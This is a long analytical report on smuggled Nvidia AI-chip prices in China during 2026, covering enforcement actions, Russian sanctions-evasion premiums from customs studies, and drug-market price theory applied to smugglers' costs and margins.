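The US government tightened enforcement against chip smuggling at the end of 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route Nvidia servers to Chinese buyers. Authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. Prosecutions like these can raise prices even if no servers are seized, because some suppliers quit and the rest charge more for the risk.

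Pan and colleagues' four sources said that prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure. The order of events fits their account, but there is no published price for February or early March to show when the rise steepened, so the claim rests on the memory of four people in the trade. Their knowledge of the market deserves some weight, particularly since they all gave the same explanation.

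President Trump's approval of H200 sales should have given Chinese buyers a strong legal alternative. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese customs officials were told to block the chips at the border, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed months later that Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies. Pan and colleagues attribute the lack of legal imports to a disagreement over conditions between the two governments, both of which had approved the exports. H200 servers held at customs reportedly carried a markup of 50%, or a price ratio of 1.5.

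Beijing therefore caused part of the premium in 2026, and attributing the whole price gap to American export controls overestimates what the controls achieved. The same problem could arise with governed chips, since China could refuse to import those as well.

MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reported that use of their models in February and March had grown by as much as six or seven times since December. They measured use in tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, and each token takes computing power. Chinese companies would have wanted many more chips that spring even if nobody had been prosecuted. The surge came in the same months as the charges against Liaw, so timing alone cannot show how much each affected prices.

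**Component costs.** Memory prices were rising worldwide. The US price of a B300 server gives a rough idea of the effect, because a crackdown on smuggling to China should not raise US prices. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the US price rose by $50,000, while the Chinese price rose by about $460,000, if the figure of 7 million yuan is right. If higher component costs added the same amount in both countries, they explain only about a ninth of the increase in China.

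That comparison makes it unlikely that the main cause was worldwide. But a shortage of smuggled servers and a surge in Chinese demand would both raise the price in China alone, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

### Older and cheaper chips

The A100 went on sale in 2020 and was far behind the newest chips by 2026, but the price of an A100 server in China still rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026. If the servers had the usual eight chips, the price per chip rose from about $3,500 to $11,000. (Tom's Hardware converts the 600,000 yuan to both $82,000 and $67,000, but it was about $88,000 at the June exchange rate.) The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

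Both prices rose by a larger percentage than the B300's, which doubled. Some of the difference comes from comparing an ordinary price at the start with a maximum at the end. Many of the A100s were already in China, so arrests abroad did not remove them from the market. Their prices probably rose because buyers who could not find or afford a B300 bought older chips instead.

This makes it unlikely that speculation in Nvidia's flagship alone caused the spring increase. The shortage had spread to computing power in general. Even at its June peak, an A100 in a server cost little more than half of what stallholders in Shenzhen were asking for one in 2023. Without a US price for used A100 servers from the same month, the premium cannot be calculated. Comparing the June price with that of a new A100 in 2023 would mix the effect of the controls with the effect of three years of ageing.

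The Financial Times found in June that renting Nvidia chips in China cost at least as much as in the United States, whereas in 2024 it had cost 40% less. Rents are better evidence of scarcity than purchase prices, because a customer who rents a server cannot be planning to resell it at a profit.

### From 8 million to 17 million yuan

The largest increase in yuan, and the hardest to explain, came between June and October. Servers in stock in Shenzhen cost more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October, about twice the June price.

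Supply came under further pressure in these months. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* mentions Commerce Department guidance that exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in restricted countries. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors brought their charges over 74 B300 servers. But none of these steps was obviously larger than the March prosecution, and no price series is detailed enough to show a jump after any of them.

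Part of the apparent jump may come from mixing different products. It is unclear from summaries of the June report whether the price of 8 million yuan was for immediate delivery. The later increase was much smaller for servers with delayed delivery. In early August, a trader quoted $1.35 million, or about 9.06 million yuan, for delivery in eight to twelve weeks. On 8 September he produced the contract at 10.3 million yuan and described the difference as a month's price rise.

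It may have been mostly tax. The September price included value-added tax, and if the August quote did not, the comparable August price was

9.06 million × 1.13 = 10.24 million yuan,

almost exactly the price in the contract. In that case advance orders barely rose in price that month. If the August quote did include tax, they rose by about 14%. Either way, the price of an advance order was about a third lower than that of a server in stock.

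Speculation probably also raised the price of servers in stock. 财经杂志 describes restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners joining the trade, most of whom never completed a deal. One owner would sell one server in stock only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. Such conditions make the quoted price a poor measure of the full cost. When prices rise every week, owners also have a reason to delay selling, which temporarily worsens the shortage even if the number of servers stays the same.

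### The Moonshot contract

According to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, the Chinese AI company Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan under an August 2026 contract (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). That is 13.5 million yuan per server, or about $2 million, which at first appears to confirm a price of that amount.

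The 13.5 million yuan figure is a rent, so it cannot go in the table beside purchase prices. Stan does not say how long the contract runs, so the monthly rent is unknown. Over three years, it would be 375,000 yuan a month, about double the highest rent reported in April. Over one year, it would be more than 1.1 million yuan a month, about six times that April rent.

Bloomberg estimated that the deal cost roughly 350% more than the going rate in the United States, which implies a US figure of about $450,000 per server. 方 gives an October rent of $7.72 per chip per hour, at which $450,000 would rent a server for about ten months. But $450,000 is also close to the price of buying a server in the United States, so Bloomberg may have compared a Chinese rent with an American purchase price.

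The loan behind the deal is more useful for estimating the price. Lingmeixin, the Beijing company that owns the servers, borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy them, or 6.25 million yuan per server. If all the money went to the servers, they cost at least that much, and the premium was at least $48,000 per chip. Banks seldom finance the whole price of equipment, so the servers probably cost more. The loan would be about 70% of the advance-order price quoted in early August, but only about 40% of the September price for servers in stock. This suggests that a buyer of 32 servers may have paid closer to the advance-order price.

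The evidence is seriously weakened because Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy and denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin, and the records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment. If the rental contract was not genuine, the bank lent against false collateral. The loan could still be real, but its amount would be a less reliable guide to what the servers cost.

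### November 2026 and the remote-access rule

Two measures in November limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad. In the first, Nvidia imposed what Downing calls a "51% non-Chinese quota" on partners that rent out its chips abroad. His 9 November article put the price of a B300 server in China at $2.8 million, about 10% more than a month earlier.

The second measure was the Commerce Department's remote-access rule, which was announced on 16 November and took effect on 19 November (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). In theory, the rule should push prices in China up, because companies that lose their rented computing abroad will look for chips there, but also down, because the foreign data centres that lose those customers will have chips to spare.

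The second effect appeared quickly. Three people told CNBC that an unusually large number of Nvidia chips had come up for sale, including thousands of B300s. Two of them said the chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the rule as its reason for selling. Data centres in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices there dipped.

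The evidence of causation is stronger for this shock than for any other in the series. The change came within ten days of the announcement and in the expected direction, and people in the market linked it to the rule. Rents also rose in China and fell in the United States, as one would expect if the rule had split the market.

The American fall is the weaker evidence in that comparison because it is measured from October, before the rule existed. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10% in November, their first monthly decline. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 attributes the drop to new supply and to differences between large and small clusters. Chips released by the rule may have added to that supply, but data centres also open new capacity regularly.

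Purchase prices in China are much harder to interpret. Quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million appeared in late November and early December, but nobody has shown that a buyer paid such a price. The Washington Post reported on B300 servers offered for sale in Shenzhen in November but could not authenticate the hardware. Resellers also told the South China Morning Post that B300s had long been out of stock, so the highest premiums in the table are among the least certain.

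Even if the quotes are right, the rule can explain only a small part of the rise since late 2025. The price of a server had already reached $2.8 million a week before the announcement. It then rose by another $200,000 to $600,000, at most about a fifth of the total increase of $2.4 million to $2.8 million. Dealers may have raised prices early because they expected the rule, since the US government had been studying how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

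Sellers in Shenzhen could ask five times the US price for B300s even though thousands were for sale abroad. Some of the gap may close with time, because dealers in August were promising delivery in eight to twelve weeks, and by early December the rule was less than three weeks old. The quantity for sale abroad is also smaller than it sounds, since a thousand chips fill only 125 servers. Many of the sellers abroad may also have been unwilling to deal with the gray market.

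The alternative is that getting chips across the border had become the bottleneck, so extra chips elsewhere would make little difference to Chinese prices. Prices in early 2027 should help to decide between these explanations. If delay was the main reason, chips released in November could begin to lower Chinese prices from about mid-January. If quotes stay near $3 million while servers remain easy to find in the rest of Asia, the border is the better explanation, provided that somebody is paying those prices.

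By then demand may have changed as well. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. Huawei launched one such chip, the Ascend 950PR, in March 2026, but in June its output was still limited and its software was well behind Nvidia's. Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is available. A dealer who believed that would have good reason to sell a $3 million server soon.

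## Prices in Russia, Iran and other restricted markets

Buyers in Russia and Iran also obtain controlled accelerators, but hardly any of the prices they pay are public. One report on Russia gives enough detail to calculate a price per chip, and there is nothing comparable for Iran. Economists know far more about what Russia has paid since 2022 for other embargoed goods, from ball bearings to machine tools. Their studies help show whether the Chinese chip premiums are unusual and likely to last.

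### Chips sold to Russia and Iran

In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million had reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That comes to

$300,000,000 / 9,000 = $33,300 per chip,

or about $267,000 for an eight-chip server. The true average is slightly higher because there were fewer than 9,000 chips. With 8,500, it would be $35,300.

An American smuggling case provides a rough reference price. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a $170 million order for 750 servers in October 2023, which fell through. The price was about $227,000 per server, or $28,300 per chip if each server had eight. Prosecutors allege that the buyers presented the servers as meant for Thailand, so the seller probably quoted an ordinary legal price. The Russian figure is about $5,000 per chip higher, or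 1.2 times the reference price.

This premium is too uncertain to use. The American order mixed servers that needed an export licence with others that did not, and the group dealt in A100s, A800s and H100s, which sell at very different prices. If the right reference price were a fifth higher, the premium would disappear. The order was also placed a year before Bloomberg's report. Totals like the $300 million usually come from customs declarations, so the figure is probably what an exporter declared at the border. A Russian company that bought the servers from an importer may have paid much more.

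Reporting from late 2026 describes offers but gives no prices. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (2026) identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, and at least one says it got them from Malaysia. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) identifies the model on offer as the B300. These are the sellers' own claims and do not prove that any server reached Russia.

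The only evidence on Iran is one sentence from a vendor in Shenzhen, who told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians also buy Nvidia chips from him, as Stan relays. The account includes no price, model or quantity.

If the vendor is right, Chinese prices set a rough minimum for what those buyers pay. A dealer who can sell a B300 server in Shenzhen for five times the US price has no reason to accept less from a customer in Moscow or Tehran, and that customer also has to get the server home. A seller with stock in Malaysia might accept somewhat less from a Russian buyer, because the server does not have to enter China. By this reasoning, the Russian price ratio for B300s in late 2026 was far above 1.2, but no published price confirms it.

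### How customs records measure prices

Customs declarations state a shipment's value and its quantity or weight. Economists divide the value by the quantity or weight to get a unit value, which they use as a stand-in for the price. For example, a shipment of 2,000 bearings declared at $30,000 has a unit value of $15 per bearing.

Russian import records often lack a count of items. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, found a count in only 43% of the records they studied, but a weight in more than 99%. They used the count where there was one and the weight elsewhere. Price per kilogram is a poor measure for electronics, though it may be adequate for goods like steel pipe.

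Changes in quality can badly distort unit values. Suppose Russia imports 100 precision bearings at $50 each and 100 basic ones at $10 each, for a unit value of $30. After sanctions, it can get only basic bearings and pays $12 for each. The unit value has fallen by 60%, even though basic bearings cost 20% more. Conversely, unit values can overstate the effect of sanctions on prices if Russia starts buying a supplier's best products while other countries keep buying the cheap ones.

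Russia's imports as a whole showed a pattern similar to the bearing example. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a study from the French research institute CEPII, calculate that in 2021 Russia paid 78% more for goods from countries that later imposed sanctions than for goods in the same product categories from other countries. Russia then switched to the cheaper suppliers, whose goods were probably of lower quality. An index of Russia's actual purchases rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, while an index that holds the products and countries of origin fixed rose by more than 50% during the year.

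**False invoicing.** A trader may understate the value of goods to keep them below a sanctions threshold. Chupilkin and colleagues suspect this happens with luxury goods, many of which the EU bans only above a certain price. An importer may also overstate the price it paid, for example to move money out of Russia. Goods declared in the wrong product category drop out of the comparison.

All these problems are worse for smuggled accelerators. Importers may want to hide what they are shipping, and a single customs category can cover both cheap processors and very expensive ones. Customs studies therefore cannot be used to estimate the premium on smuggled chips, but they can show how embargoes usually affect prices.

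### How much more Russia pays

Chupilkin and colleagues used records of individual import transactions from January 2016 to December 2023, including about 12 million from 2022. The records include trademarks, so the researchers could compare Western brands with other brands of the same product in the same month, before and after sanctions began in March 2022. A general rise in Russian demand for the product would affect both groups and cancel out of the comparison.

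Unit values of Western-branded goods rose about 20% more than those of the other brands. In a broader sample, the extra increase was about 19% for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and 5% for luxury goods. The increase was 34% where the brand owner had announced a complete withdrawal from Russia, and 6% where it was largely continuing business there. Nvidia's gray-market chips are closer to the complete-withdrawal case, since Nvidia refuses to support them.

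These figures probably understate what the embargo cost Russia. If Chinese manufacturers raised their own prices after Western competitors left, the comparison would leave out that increase too.

Emlinger and Lefebvre avoid this problem by comparing what Russia and other countries paid for the same category of product from the same country of origin, using monthly trade declarations from 2020 to June 2024. Russia's prices rose by 13% on average relative to those of other buyers. For strategic goods, which the EU has identified as important to Russian weapons, the increase was 122% when the goods came from countries that had not sanctioned Russia.

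The study splits that 122% into two parts. The price charged by the exporter rose by about 45%, and the ratio between the value at the Russian border and the exporter's price rose by about 53%:

1.45 × 1.53 = 2.22.

Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the second part to transport and insurance. These costs probably don't explain all of it, because they would have to exceed half the value of the goods. The Russian and foreign customs services record the two values separately, so the gap may also reflect a middleman's markup or a false declaration.

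In this study, the goods most comparable to smuggled chips are strategic goods that a third country imports from the West and re-exports to Russia. The exporter's price for these goods rose by about 58%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no increase.

Studies of Chinese goods find larger increases. *From Sanctions to Price Surges* (2025), by the Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola, compares sanctioned products with other products and, for China and Turkey, exports to Russia with exports elsewhere. Between 2021 and 2024, prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russia and by 9% for other buyers, according to *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025). Russia's prices therefore rose by 72% relative to those for other buyers (1.87 / 1.09 = 1.72).

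Russia spent more on some goods and got less of them. In one example from Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia's spending on Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% while the volume fell by 13%, so the price per unit roughly doubled. Across 14 exporting countries, prices of controlled goods rose by 75%, while prices of other goods did not rise. Ukrinform describes the 75% as an average and RBC-Ukraine as a median, which a few extreme products would affect much less.

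The highest figure comes from *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics. It covers 50 types of goods on the Common High Priority list, which the United States, the EU and their allies use for items critical to Russia's war in Ukraine. In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for these goods than China's other customers did, or four times the price. But Russia's premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war.

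Both premiums can be correct even though China supplies about three-quarters of these goods. The 300% premium is relative to what other countries pay China, and the lower one is relative to what all importers pay all exporters. Chinese goods can cost Russia far more than they cost Vietnam and still be close to the world average price. Russia may also be buying better Chinese products to replace Western ones, which would inflate the 300% figure. In 2021 Russia was already paying China more than other countries did, so sanctions cannot explain the whole premium.

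| Comparison | Price ratio | Period | Change over time | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western against other brands in Russia | 1.2–1.25* | 2022–2023 | Rose until mid-2023, then level | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Strategic goods from countries without sanctions, Russia against other buyers | 2.2* | February 2022 to June 2024 | Only an average for the period | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Controlled Chinese goods, Russia against other buyers | 1.7* | 2021–2024 | Apparently still growing | Korhonen and Simola |
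| War-critical goods from China, Russia against China's other customers | About 4 | 2025 | Rising since 2023 | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| War-critical goods from all suppliers, Russia against the world price | Mostly below 1.5 | Since 2022 | Recently falling | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

An asterisk marks a change since before the sanctions. This change equals the price ratio only if, before the sanctions, Russia paid the same as the comparison group or the two groups of brands cost the same.

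The premium can be modest even when Russian buyers cannot get everything they want, because unit values cover only completed purchases and leave out companies that gave up. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023 relative to other products, and that rerouting through third countries made up for only about half the loss.

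### Are the chip premiums extreme?

Most price ratios for AI chips in China up to April 2026 were below 2 and would not stand out in this table. The ratios above 5 in November and December 2026 exceed even the figure for Chinese sales to Russia.

The comparison may exaggerate how unusual the chip premiums are. The Russian figures are averages over many products, some of which must have had much higher premiums. They also exclude markups added after the goods cross the border, whereas a Shenzhen quote includes every dealer's markup and may be higher than anyone paid. Even so, a ratio above 5 is better treated as the result of an exceptional shortage than as the normal cost of getting around an embargo.

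Even ordinary percentage premiums would be large in dollars because the chips are so expensive. On a B300 that costs about $69,000 in the United States, a 25% premium is $17,000 and a 122% premium is $84,000. At the asking prices of early December, the premium was more than $300,000.

### Do premiums fade as routes mature?

The fixed-basket price index for Russian imports as a whole rose by more than 50% in 2022 but later settled at about 20% above its level at the end of 2021. The premium on Western brands, however, rose from May 2022 until mid-2023 and then stayed near 25 percentage points until the data end in December. The premium lasted even though the routes were by then well established and more Russian importers were competing to sell the same brands.

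New sellers do not necessarily bring prices down quickly. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) uses firm-level Turkish customs data. More than 8,000 Turkish firms started selling to Russia after the invasion, yet firms already exporting there raised their prices. The study excludes re-exports, so the increase cannot come from Western goods passing through Turkey.

The premium Russia pays for Chinese computer-controlled machine tools grew as Russia became more dependent on China. Before the war, when Russia bought most of its machines from the West, it paid only slightly more than China's other customers. By 2025 it had few alternatives, and the premium was near 300%. The premium Russia pays across all suppliers has fallen recently, but Risinger and Hilgenstock say the decline needs more investigation.

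The results for integrated circuits are the most relevant to AI chips but also among the least certain. The premium on circuits from China was among the smallest of any group. But Hong Kong, for which the data are only partial, took over much of the trade in processors, probably including Western ones. The low premium may therefore apply mainly to simpler Chinese parts.

Russia's experience suggests that a premium depends more on the number of alternatives than on how long the supply route has existed. That fits the Chinese chip market, where the B200 premium fell as shipments arrived, but the B300 premium rose even though dealers already had experience in the trade. Today's premium may therefore not shrink with time alone, but more smuggled supply, legal imports or a good enough Chinese chip could each reduce it.

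## What the premium pays for: smugglers' costs, profit and buyers' valuations

A buyer in Shenzhen who pays $20,000 more than the US price for a chip covers the seller's extra costs and usually gives the seller a profit as well. The costs are likely to last as long as the controls do, but a large profit attracts competitors who may charge less. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of the premium is profit. The chip may be worth far more to the buyer than the gray-market price.

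### Supply and demand for smuggled chips

A supply and demand diagram for this market has the number of chips sold in China each quarter on the horizontal axis and the price per chip on the vertical axis. The demand line slopes down because buyers are ordered from the most they would pay for a chip to the least. The supply line slopes up because chips are ordered from the lowest full cost of delivery to the highest. Full cost includes the purchase price, the expense of smuggling and whatever compensation the seller demands for the risk of losing the goods or going to prison. It varies because some sellers have better contacts or less to fear from American prosecutors.

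Suppose the reference price is $30,000. The keenest buyer would pay $100,000, and valuations fall by $5,000 with every further thousand chips. The cheapest smuggler can deliver a chip for little more than $30,000, and full cost rises by $2,000 with every further thousand. If q is the number of chips in thousands, the two lines cross where

100 − 5q = 30 + 2q (in thousands of dollars),

which gives 10,000 chips at $50,000 each.

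The gray-market price settles where buyers want as many chips as sellers are willing to deliver. If it were lower, some buyers who couldn't get a chip would offer more, and if it were higher, sellers would be left with stock. At the settled price, the marginal buyer is barely willing to buy. If sellers compete and can deliver more chips when the price rises, the price also equals the full cost of the marginal seller, who is barely willing to sell.

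All other buyers would have paid more, and all other sellers would have accepted less. The buyers in this example value their chips at $75,000 on average, which is $25,000 more than they pay. Sellers spend an average of $10,000 per chip on smuggling, so half of the $20,000 premium is economic rent.

Small changes to the example show how little the premium reveals on its own:

| Version of the example | Chips sold | Price | Premium | Buyers' average valuation | Average smuggling cost | Average rent |
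|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $75,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Smuggling becomes easier | 12,500 | $37,500 | $7,500 | $68,750 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Demand is weaker | 3,750 | $37,500 | $7,500 | $46,875 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Only 4,000 chips get through | 4,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | $4,000 | $46,000 |

If smuggling becomes easier, so that full cost rises by only $600 with every additional thousand chips, the premium falls to $7,500, even though the keenest buyer would still pay $100,000. A small premium can therefore mean that the controls are easy to evade. It can also mean that demand is weak, since the premium would be the same $7,500 if the keenest buyer would pay only $56,250. The number of chips sold distinguishes the two cases, because it is more than three times as large when the controls are easy to evade.

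A large premium can consist almost entirely of rent. Suppose arrests suddenly limit supply to the 4,000 chips that are cheapest to smuggle. The price rises to $80,000, which is what the marginal buyer will pay. The remaining sellers spend only $4,000 per chip on smuggling, so the other $46,000 of the premium is rent until new sellers enter the market. Total rent rises from $100 million to $184 million, although sales fall by 60%. The smugglers may not keep this money themselves. It goes to whoever controls what is scarce, which could be a contact who can obtain servers or a stock of servers already in Shenzhen.

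The demand line shows what buyers would pay for a smuggled chip given their alternatives, so a company that can rent the same computing power abroad will not pay much more than the rent. When the US government restricted such rentals in November 2026, smuggled chips became more valuable to some companies even if their need for computing had not changed. The line excludes companies that refuse to break compliance rules, which in 2025 included leading Chinese AI developers. Speculators are also on the line, and their valuations are guesses about the resale price.

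### What economists learned from illegal drugs

The main theory of prices in illegal markets comes from research on drugs. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set it out in *Risks and Prices* (1986), arguing that dealers pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. Caulkins and Reuter explain in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010) that these costs include compensation for danger. Part of a dealer's income makes up for the risk of prison or violence, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places.

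The economists Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned this into a formula. They assume that sellers compete and all have the same costs. If c is the legal cost of the good, A the extra expense of operating illegally, p the chance of losing a unit to the authorities and F the punishment per lost unit, expressed in money, then

P = c + A + θ(c + A) + θF, where θ = p / (1 − p).

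The ratio θ appears because the smuggler has to recover the cost of lost chips from the sale of the rest. A smuggler who buys 100 chips and loses ten has 90 left to sell, so each sale has to cover one-ninth of the cost of a lost chip.

Take a chip with a legal price of $30,000, smuggling expenses of $3,000, a one-in-ten chance of loss and a punishment equivalent to $20,000 per lost chip. The price is

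$33,000 + $33,000 / 9 + $20,000 / 9 = $38,900,

and the premium is $8,900. Of this, $3,000 pays for the smuggling, $3,700 for lost chips and $2,200 for the risk of punishment. There is no rent, because sellers on average only break even.

A seller who happens to lose nothing makes $5,900 per chip. Becker and colleagues point out that harsher punishment increases the profits of those who escape it, because the market price rises to cover every seller's risk. A large profit on a successful deal is therefore weak evidence of rent. An estimate of rent must also count failed deals, which traders have less reason to tell reporters about.

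Sellers with lower costs do earn rent, which Becker and colleagues cover in an extension of the model. They conclude that enforcement raises prices most effectively when it targets marginal sellers, while pressure on low-cost sellers mainly reduces their profits. That holds if the low-cost sellers stay in business. An arrest that shuts down a large supplier removes its chips from the market and can raise the price sharply, as in the last version of the example.

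The price of a smuggled chip breaks down differently from the price of an illegal drug. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the US retail price of cocaine in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1%, seizures of drugs and assets 8–11%, the risk of prison 24% and the risk of violence 33%. An AI chip is already expensive where it is legal, and its reference price is more than half the Chinese price whenever the price ratio is below 2. Reports of the chip trade describe fraud and broken contracts, not violence.

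Reuter and Kleiman expected greater risks for drug importers to raise retail prices only modestly, because most of the retail price is added after import. The cost of getting chips into China is a much larger part of their final price, so border enforcement that raises this cost should affect the price more.

Even for drugs, however, there is little good evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices. The US price of cocaine fell by three-quarters between 1985 and 2005, although Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a seller's risk of imprisonment rose more than fivefold. Pollack and Reuter (2014) found in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* that prohibition itself makes drugs far more expensive, but they found little evidence that prices rise further when arrests, prison terms or seizures become more likely. They also warn that the studies are few and have serious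 flaws.

The prosecutions of 2026 may have affected chip prices. The formula describes a market that has had time to adjust, and Caulkins and Reuter acknowledge that a shock can push prices far from their long-run level for weeks or months. Chinese chip prices in 2026 look more like the result of such a shock. If so, the increase is better evidence of how few servers were available than of how much smugglers charge for risk.

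### Markups in reported deals

Three deals reported in 2024 are large enough to compare. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing power. Its study *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the manufacturer's prices for two of the deals and resale values for all three. The markup below is the resale price minus the purchase price, and the gross margin is the markup as a share of the resale price.

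| Deal | Purchase price per chip | Resale price per chip | Markup per chip | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips, bought for about $50m and sold for $103m | $25,000 | $51,500 | $26,500 | 51% |
| 4,800 chips, bought for about $180m and sold for $230m | $37,500 | $47,900 | $10,400 | 22% |
| 2,400 H100s, sold for $120m | Not listed | $50,000 | – | – |

If a seller has no other expenses, the gross margin is also the share of chips the seller could lose and still break even. That share was 22% for the seller of the 4,800 chips and 51% for the seller of the 2,000.

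The resale prices are within 8% of one another, as expected if the sellers were competing in the same market. The markups differ because the purchase prices differ. One seller may have had a much cheaper source, in which case most of the difference was economic rent. But the $50 million figure is round and may be an estimate of what the hardware normally cost rather than what this seller paid. If the seller paid $37,500 per chip, as in the larger deal, the markup was $14,000 and the gross margin was 27%.

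Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three deals reported by the New York Times and the technology publication The Information. That is two and a half times the $55 million BIS had for enforcing all export controls in 2024. The deals appear to be the three in the table. The first two have a combined markup of $103 million, which would leave $37 million for the third deal, the sale of 2,400 H100s, or about $15,000 per chip.

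This $140 million is probably gross profit, since the markups on the first two deals already account for so much of it. It would still have to cover freight, commissions and losses on other shipments. The comparison with BIS also leaves out what prosecutors, customs officers and other agencies spend on these cases.

Grunewald and Fist estimate smugglers' gross profit across the whole trade by taking the median price ratio in the reports they collected, 1.3, and assuming that smugglers sell 100,000 chips a year. They arrive at $900 million, or $9,000 per chip, which implies a purchase price of $30,000 per chip. They describe the $900 million as money that smugglers could spend on their operations, more than sixteen times the BIS enforcement budget, but any money spent that way would not be left as profit. The $9,000 is close to the $8,900 premium in the worked example, which included no rent,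 so a premium of that size could consist entirely of costs.

### The price of legal risk

American cases carry severe maximum penalties. Benlin Yuan, a defendant in a case the US government announced in December 2025, faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million on a charge of conspiring to violate the export control law, according to the Justice Department. A separate charge of conspiring to smuggle goods carries up to ten years. In October 2026, the Justice Department announced a three-count indictment of a business owner (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026), who also faces up to 20 years (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

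Actual prison sentences can be much shorter than the 20-year maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One case does not establish an average, and judges may treat organisers of larger schemes more harshly. But a smuggler who knows of such cases will probably demand less compensation for the risk of prison than the maximum would suggest.

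To turn prison terms into a cost per chip, suppose that five people each face a one-in-four chance of conviction and want $1 million for each year they expect to spend in prison. These are only illustrative figures. If a conviction leads to one year in prison, the group needs

5 × 1/4 × $1 million = $1.25 million.

That is $625 per chip for a deal of 2,000 chips and $3,125 per chip for a deal of 400. With ten-year sentences, the amounts rise to $6,250 and $31,250. Legal risk therefore costs less per chip in larger deals, unless those deals also attract more attention or longer sentences.

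A one-in-four chance is probably too high for most participants. It is close to Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of smuggled computing power that authorities or journalists detect, which has a range of 10% to 80%. That assumption draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because there is no direct measurement for chips. Detection by a journalist does not by itself lead to prison, and American prosecutors may be unable to arrest a suspect who stays abroad. Sellers inside China face little legal risk from resale.

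Fines could, in theory, matter more than prison. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to Axios' *DOJ* (2025), the company could be fined up to twice its gross gain. A company with a one-in-four chance of paying that maximum should expect to lose half its gain, or all of it if the chance is one in two. In the deal with a $26,500 markup, a one-in-four chance would mean an expected fine of $13,250 per chip.

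However, smugglers can often avoid paying fines. Becker and colleagues note that illegal sellers may have too little money for large fines to deter them. A company that exists only to buy one shipment can have no money left by the time a court fines it. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several deals from 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million, but they report that BIS has been reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew of the violation.

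Smugglers lose money when authorities seize their goods, even if they never pay a fine. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the Hao Global case, the Dallas Express reports. In a Florida case, Fortune (2026) reports, 400 A100s reached China, but law enforcement stopped shipments of 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s. If each supercomputer held eight chips, the group lost 130 of 530 chips, or about half of the total value at $10,000 per A100 and $30,000 per H100 or H200.

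These loss rates come from groups that the authorities caught, so they are too high to use for the whole trade. An undetected group may have lost nothing. The rates do show that one failed shipment can wipe out the profit from several successful ones when the markup is only 20 or 30%.

### Dividing up a premium

Freight is a minor cost. Even at $4,000 per server, including insurance, it would add only $500 per chip. Setting up a company abroad costs a few thousand dollars, according to Grunewald and Fist, or only a dollar or two per chip in a deal for 2,400 chips. Value-added tax can be much larger, but it is not a cost of smuggling.

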